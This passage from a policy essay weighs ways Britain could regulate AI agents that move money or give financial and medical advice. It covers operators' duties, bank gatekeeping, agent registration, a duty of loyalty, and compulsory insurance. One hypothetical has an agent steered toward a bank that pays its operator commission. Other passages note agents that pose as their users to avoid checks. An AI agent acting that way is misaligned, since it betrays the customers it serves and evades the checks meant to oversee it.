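The draft doesn't cover a model maker that sells access to its model to an app company, because the model maker doesn't control the connection to the customer's account. If the model maker updates the model and the app's agent starts to read "leave £500 in my account" as "move £500 out", the app company has to refund its customers. It can then try to recover the money from the model maker, although their contract may limit how much it can claim. This arrangement is good for customers as long as the app company can afford the refunds.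 If the model maker offers its own agent and controls the connection to customers' accounts, it becomes an operator and has the same duties as the app company.

The app company is plainly an operator, but it could easily avoid the rule by showing customers a confirmation button before each order. The agent would then fall outside the first clause, even if most customers tap without reading. Extending the rule to confirmed orders would prevent this, but might cover every banking app that suggests a transfer. A better fix would be to count a confirmation only if the customer can see the amount and recipient, and not if one tap approves a whole batch. This would stop the most obvious abuses, though customers could still confirm orders carelessly.

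The hardest case is a hobbyist who builds an agent from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and publishes the code for free. Suppose 20,000 people install it on their own computers. The hobbyist doesn't control their accounts, and the users are exempt because they run the agent on their own money. Nobody would have broken the rule even if a mistake in the code sent the users' savings to the wrong place.

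The Treasury could extend the duties to anyone who publishes code for a financial agent. That would cover volunteers who do not know who uses their work. Some would stop publishing, and others would move their code to anonymous sites abroad. It seems better to exempt these volunteers while few people know how to install such an agent. A company that runs the free code on its own servers and links it to customers' accounts would be an operator, even if it charged nothing.

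This exemption could apply much more widely as AI gets better at writing software. A saver may soon be able to ask a chatbot to build an agent on her computer and connect it to her bank. She would count as the operator of her own agent, although she might understand it no better than one she had bought. The Treasury could respond by making the chatbot company responsible for financial agents that its product builds. But if she used an open-weight model, there would be no such company, and her bank would be the only business that could stop a bad transfer.

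### Putting duties on the licensed gatekeeper

Regulators could make banks and brokers responsible for the agents they allow into customers' accounts, since these firms can refuse an agent access. The FCA already holds firms and their senior managers responsible for agents they use themselves, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A gatekeeper rule would extend this responsibility to the agents that customers use.

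This approach is attractive because regulators already supervise these firms, which have money to pay compensation and a licence to lose. But a bank that has to pay for an outside agent's mistakes will be cautious about letting it in. Freshfields explains that firms are likely to make customers confirm each step if they can't clearly establish who is responsible for a loss. A customer who wanted an agent to move her savings every week would then have to approve every transfer, and might decide the agent wasn't worth having. Banks could also use safety as an excuse to exclude agents that help customers switch to competitors.

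The easiest way around a gatekeeper is to give the agent a password and let it log in as the customer. Banks can look for signs of automated use, but a capable agent can use a website much as a person does. A gatekeeper also has nothing to check when the product only gives advice, as when a chatbot recommends waiting until morning and a patient with chest pain decides to stay at home.

### Registering or licensing the agent

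Another option is to give each agent an identity that banks can check. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority their users give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions. The plans follow Mills's recommendation that the FCA lead work on a trusted framework for agents. He would prefer to build the standards into Open Finance, a project that lets customers share their financial data with other companies. The FCA could also write a separate protocol, or work with other countries or other British regulators.

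Registration should identify a person or company responsible for the agent. Software has no legal personality in Britain, so a customer can't sue it. If a bank received an order from a registered agent, it could look up the operator and check that the customer had given permission and that the order was within her limits. Mills points out that current payment systems are designed for a human to approve each payment, so banks will need something like this whatever else the government decides.

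A licence would go further by requiring the agent to pass a test before it could be used. The cost depends on how often the operator would have to repeat the test. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, or more than two a month. If each new model required a three-month test, an agent that always switched to the newest one would never have a valid licence. If the operator had to test only once, it could pass with a cautious model and replace it the next day. Large companies could probably cope with repeated tests, but a start-up might run out of money while it waited.

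Here too, an unregistered agent can avoid the system by posing as its user. Registration works best if it brings some benefit, such as faster access to accounts or permission to make small payments without confirmation. Mills also warns that Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI, so that many people adopt agents before the standards exist.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

A human agent who handles someone's affairs usually has a legal duty to put that person's interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* (Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, 2025) draws on this duty and argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty when designing agents. Legislators could make loyalty a legal duty for any company that offers an agent to consumers.

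Suppose an agent is choosing a savings account for a customer with £10,000. Bank A pays 4.5 percent interest. Bank B pays 4.2 percent, but gives the agent's operator £40 for each new customer. If the agent picks bank B, the operator gains £40 and the customer earns £30 less interest in a year. A duty of loyalty would require the operator to choose bank A, or at least to keep the £40 from affecting the choice. The duty would apply whatever the operator's business model, so it would cover paid rankings that fall outside the definition of advice. In medicine, it could stop a health chatbot from favouring clinics that pay the chatbot's maker when it refers patients.

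Some free services would lose income and might start to charge. Disloyalty would also be hard to prove, because an operator could say that its model recommended bank B for its customer service, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. A regulator could get better evidence by running the agent many times with and without the payment and comparing the results.

The operator's easiest way around the duty of loyalty is to narrow the choice. If its agent compares only banks that pay commission, the agent can comply by recommending the best of them, even if all of them are poor. The operator could also ask customers to accept conflicts of interest in terms that few of them read. A useful duty would therefore need to cover which products the agent compares, and customers should not be able to waive it. Even then, it would not address errors unrelated to conflicts of interest, such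 as a triage chatbot missing a heart attack.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Governments could instead make operators pay for the harm their agents cause and require them to buy insurance to cover it. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers have good reason to set safety standards and check that customers meet them, since insurers pay for the losses. The founders would gain from a legal requirement to buy insurance, but their argument is good. British advice firms already have to carry insurance for similar reasons.

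The main difficulty is pricing the risk. Suppose an operator has 100,000 customers, and each year one in 1,000 of them loses £300 because of an isolated mistake. The losses come to £30,000 a year, or 30p per customer. If a bad update cost 10 percent of the customers £300 each in a single day, the losses would be £3 million, a hundred times the ordinary yearly total.

| How often a bad update happens (invented figures) | Average yearly loss per customer, including isolated mistakes |
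|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | £1.80 |
| Once in 2 years | £15.30 |

The fair premium depends almost entirely on how often bad updates happen, and insurers have very little history of them. If several operators use the same model, they may all make claims on the same day, so an insurer can't reduce its risk much by insuring more of them. Some insurers might refuse to cover agents, and a legal requirement to carry insurance would then keep those agents off the market.

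Liability also needs a clear rule about what the customer has to prove. She could fairly easily show that an agent spent £1,000 after she told it to spend £100. Showing that a recommendation was careless is harder, particularly because sensible investments can also fall in value. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better for agents that exceed their instructions than for chatbots that give advice.

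An operator could avoid paying by putting the agent in a company abroad that has no insurance and few assets. Banks could refuse agents that lack proof of insurance, but that would bring back the problem of agents posing as their users. A policy could also meet the legal requirement but exclude the losses customers are most likely to suffer, so the government would have to specify what policies must cover.

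For agents that move money, the most promising combination of these designs would require operators to register, refund orders that fall outside the customer's instructions, and carry insurance to cover those refunds. Banks would be responsible only for checking the registration, which should make them more willing to admit agents. A duty of loyalty would be most useful where operators are paid by the companies whose products they recommend.

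### The case for waiting

SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued for patience in a 2026 speech to a technology conference, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said the SEC would not "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow", and pointed to the electronic trading systems that spread in the 1990s. The SEC first reassured their operators through a series of no-action letters. After several years it wrote rules that let them operate as brokers instead of meeting the heavier requirements for stock exchanges. Atkins thinks that forcing them into the existing rules from the start would have held back a useful technology.

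Regulating early carries risks. A law written for chatbots in 2023 might have covered wrong answers in detail but omitted agents that place orders. Large companies can also absorb the cost of a bad rule more easily than their smaller competitors, so acting too soon could leave customers with less choice later.

The SEC had more information in the 1990s than regulators have about AI today. Companies that asked for a no-action letter had to describe what they were doing, so the agency knew which systems existed and how they worked. A chatbot company that believes it needs no licence has little reason to ask. The FCA is somewhat better placed because, according to Albu, it is talking to companies that want to offer personal agents in Britain, but those talks are unlikely to show how much money customers lose.

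How long regulators wait should depend on how many people use the agents. Suppose one user in 1,000 loses £300 a year, and rules that prevented all of these losses would cost operators £1 million a year. With 100,000 users, the losses would be £30,000, far less than the cost of the rules. The FCA estimates that 11 million British adults would be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. If they all did, the losses would be £3.3 million and the rules would be worth having. A regulator that doesn't know the number of users or the rate of losses can't tell whether the rules would save more than they cost.

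Mills suggests that the FCA monitor how much people rely on AI and prepare to intervene if it finds harm, distorted competition or regulatory arbitrage. The FCA could gather some of this evidence through the Designated Activities Regime without writing a full set of rules. The Treasury could designate the operation of financial agents and let the FCA require operators only to register and to report their number of users and known losses. Operators would miss some losses, because a customer who bought a bad investment may not find out for years. But the FCA would quickly learn from the reports if an agent was sending money to the wrong accounts, and a company with ten customers could probably complete its reports in an afternoon.
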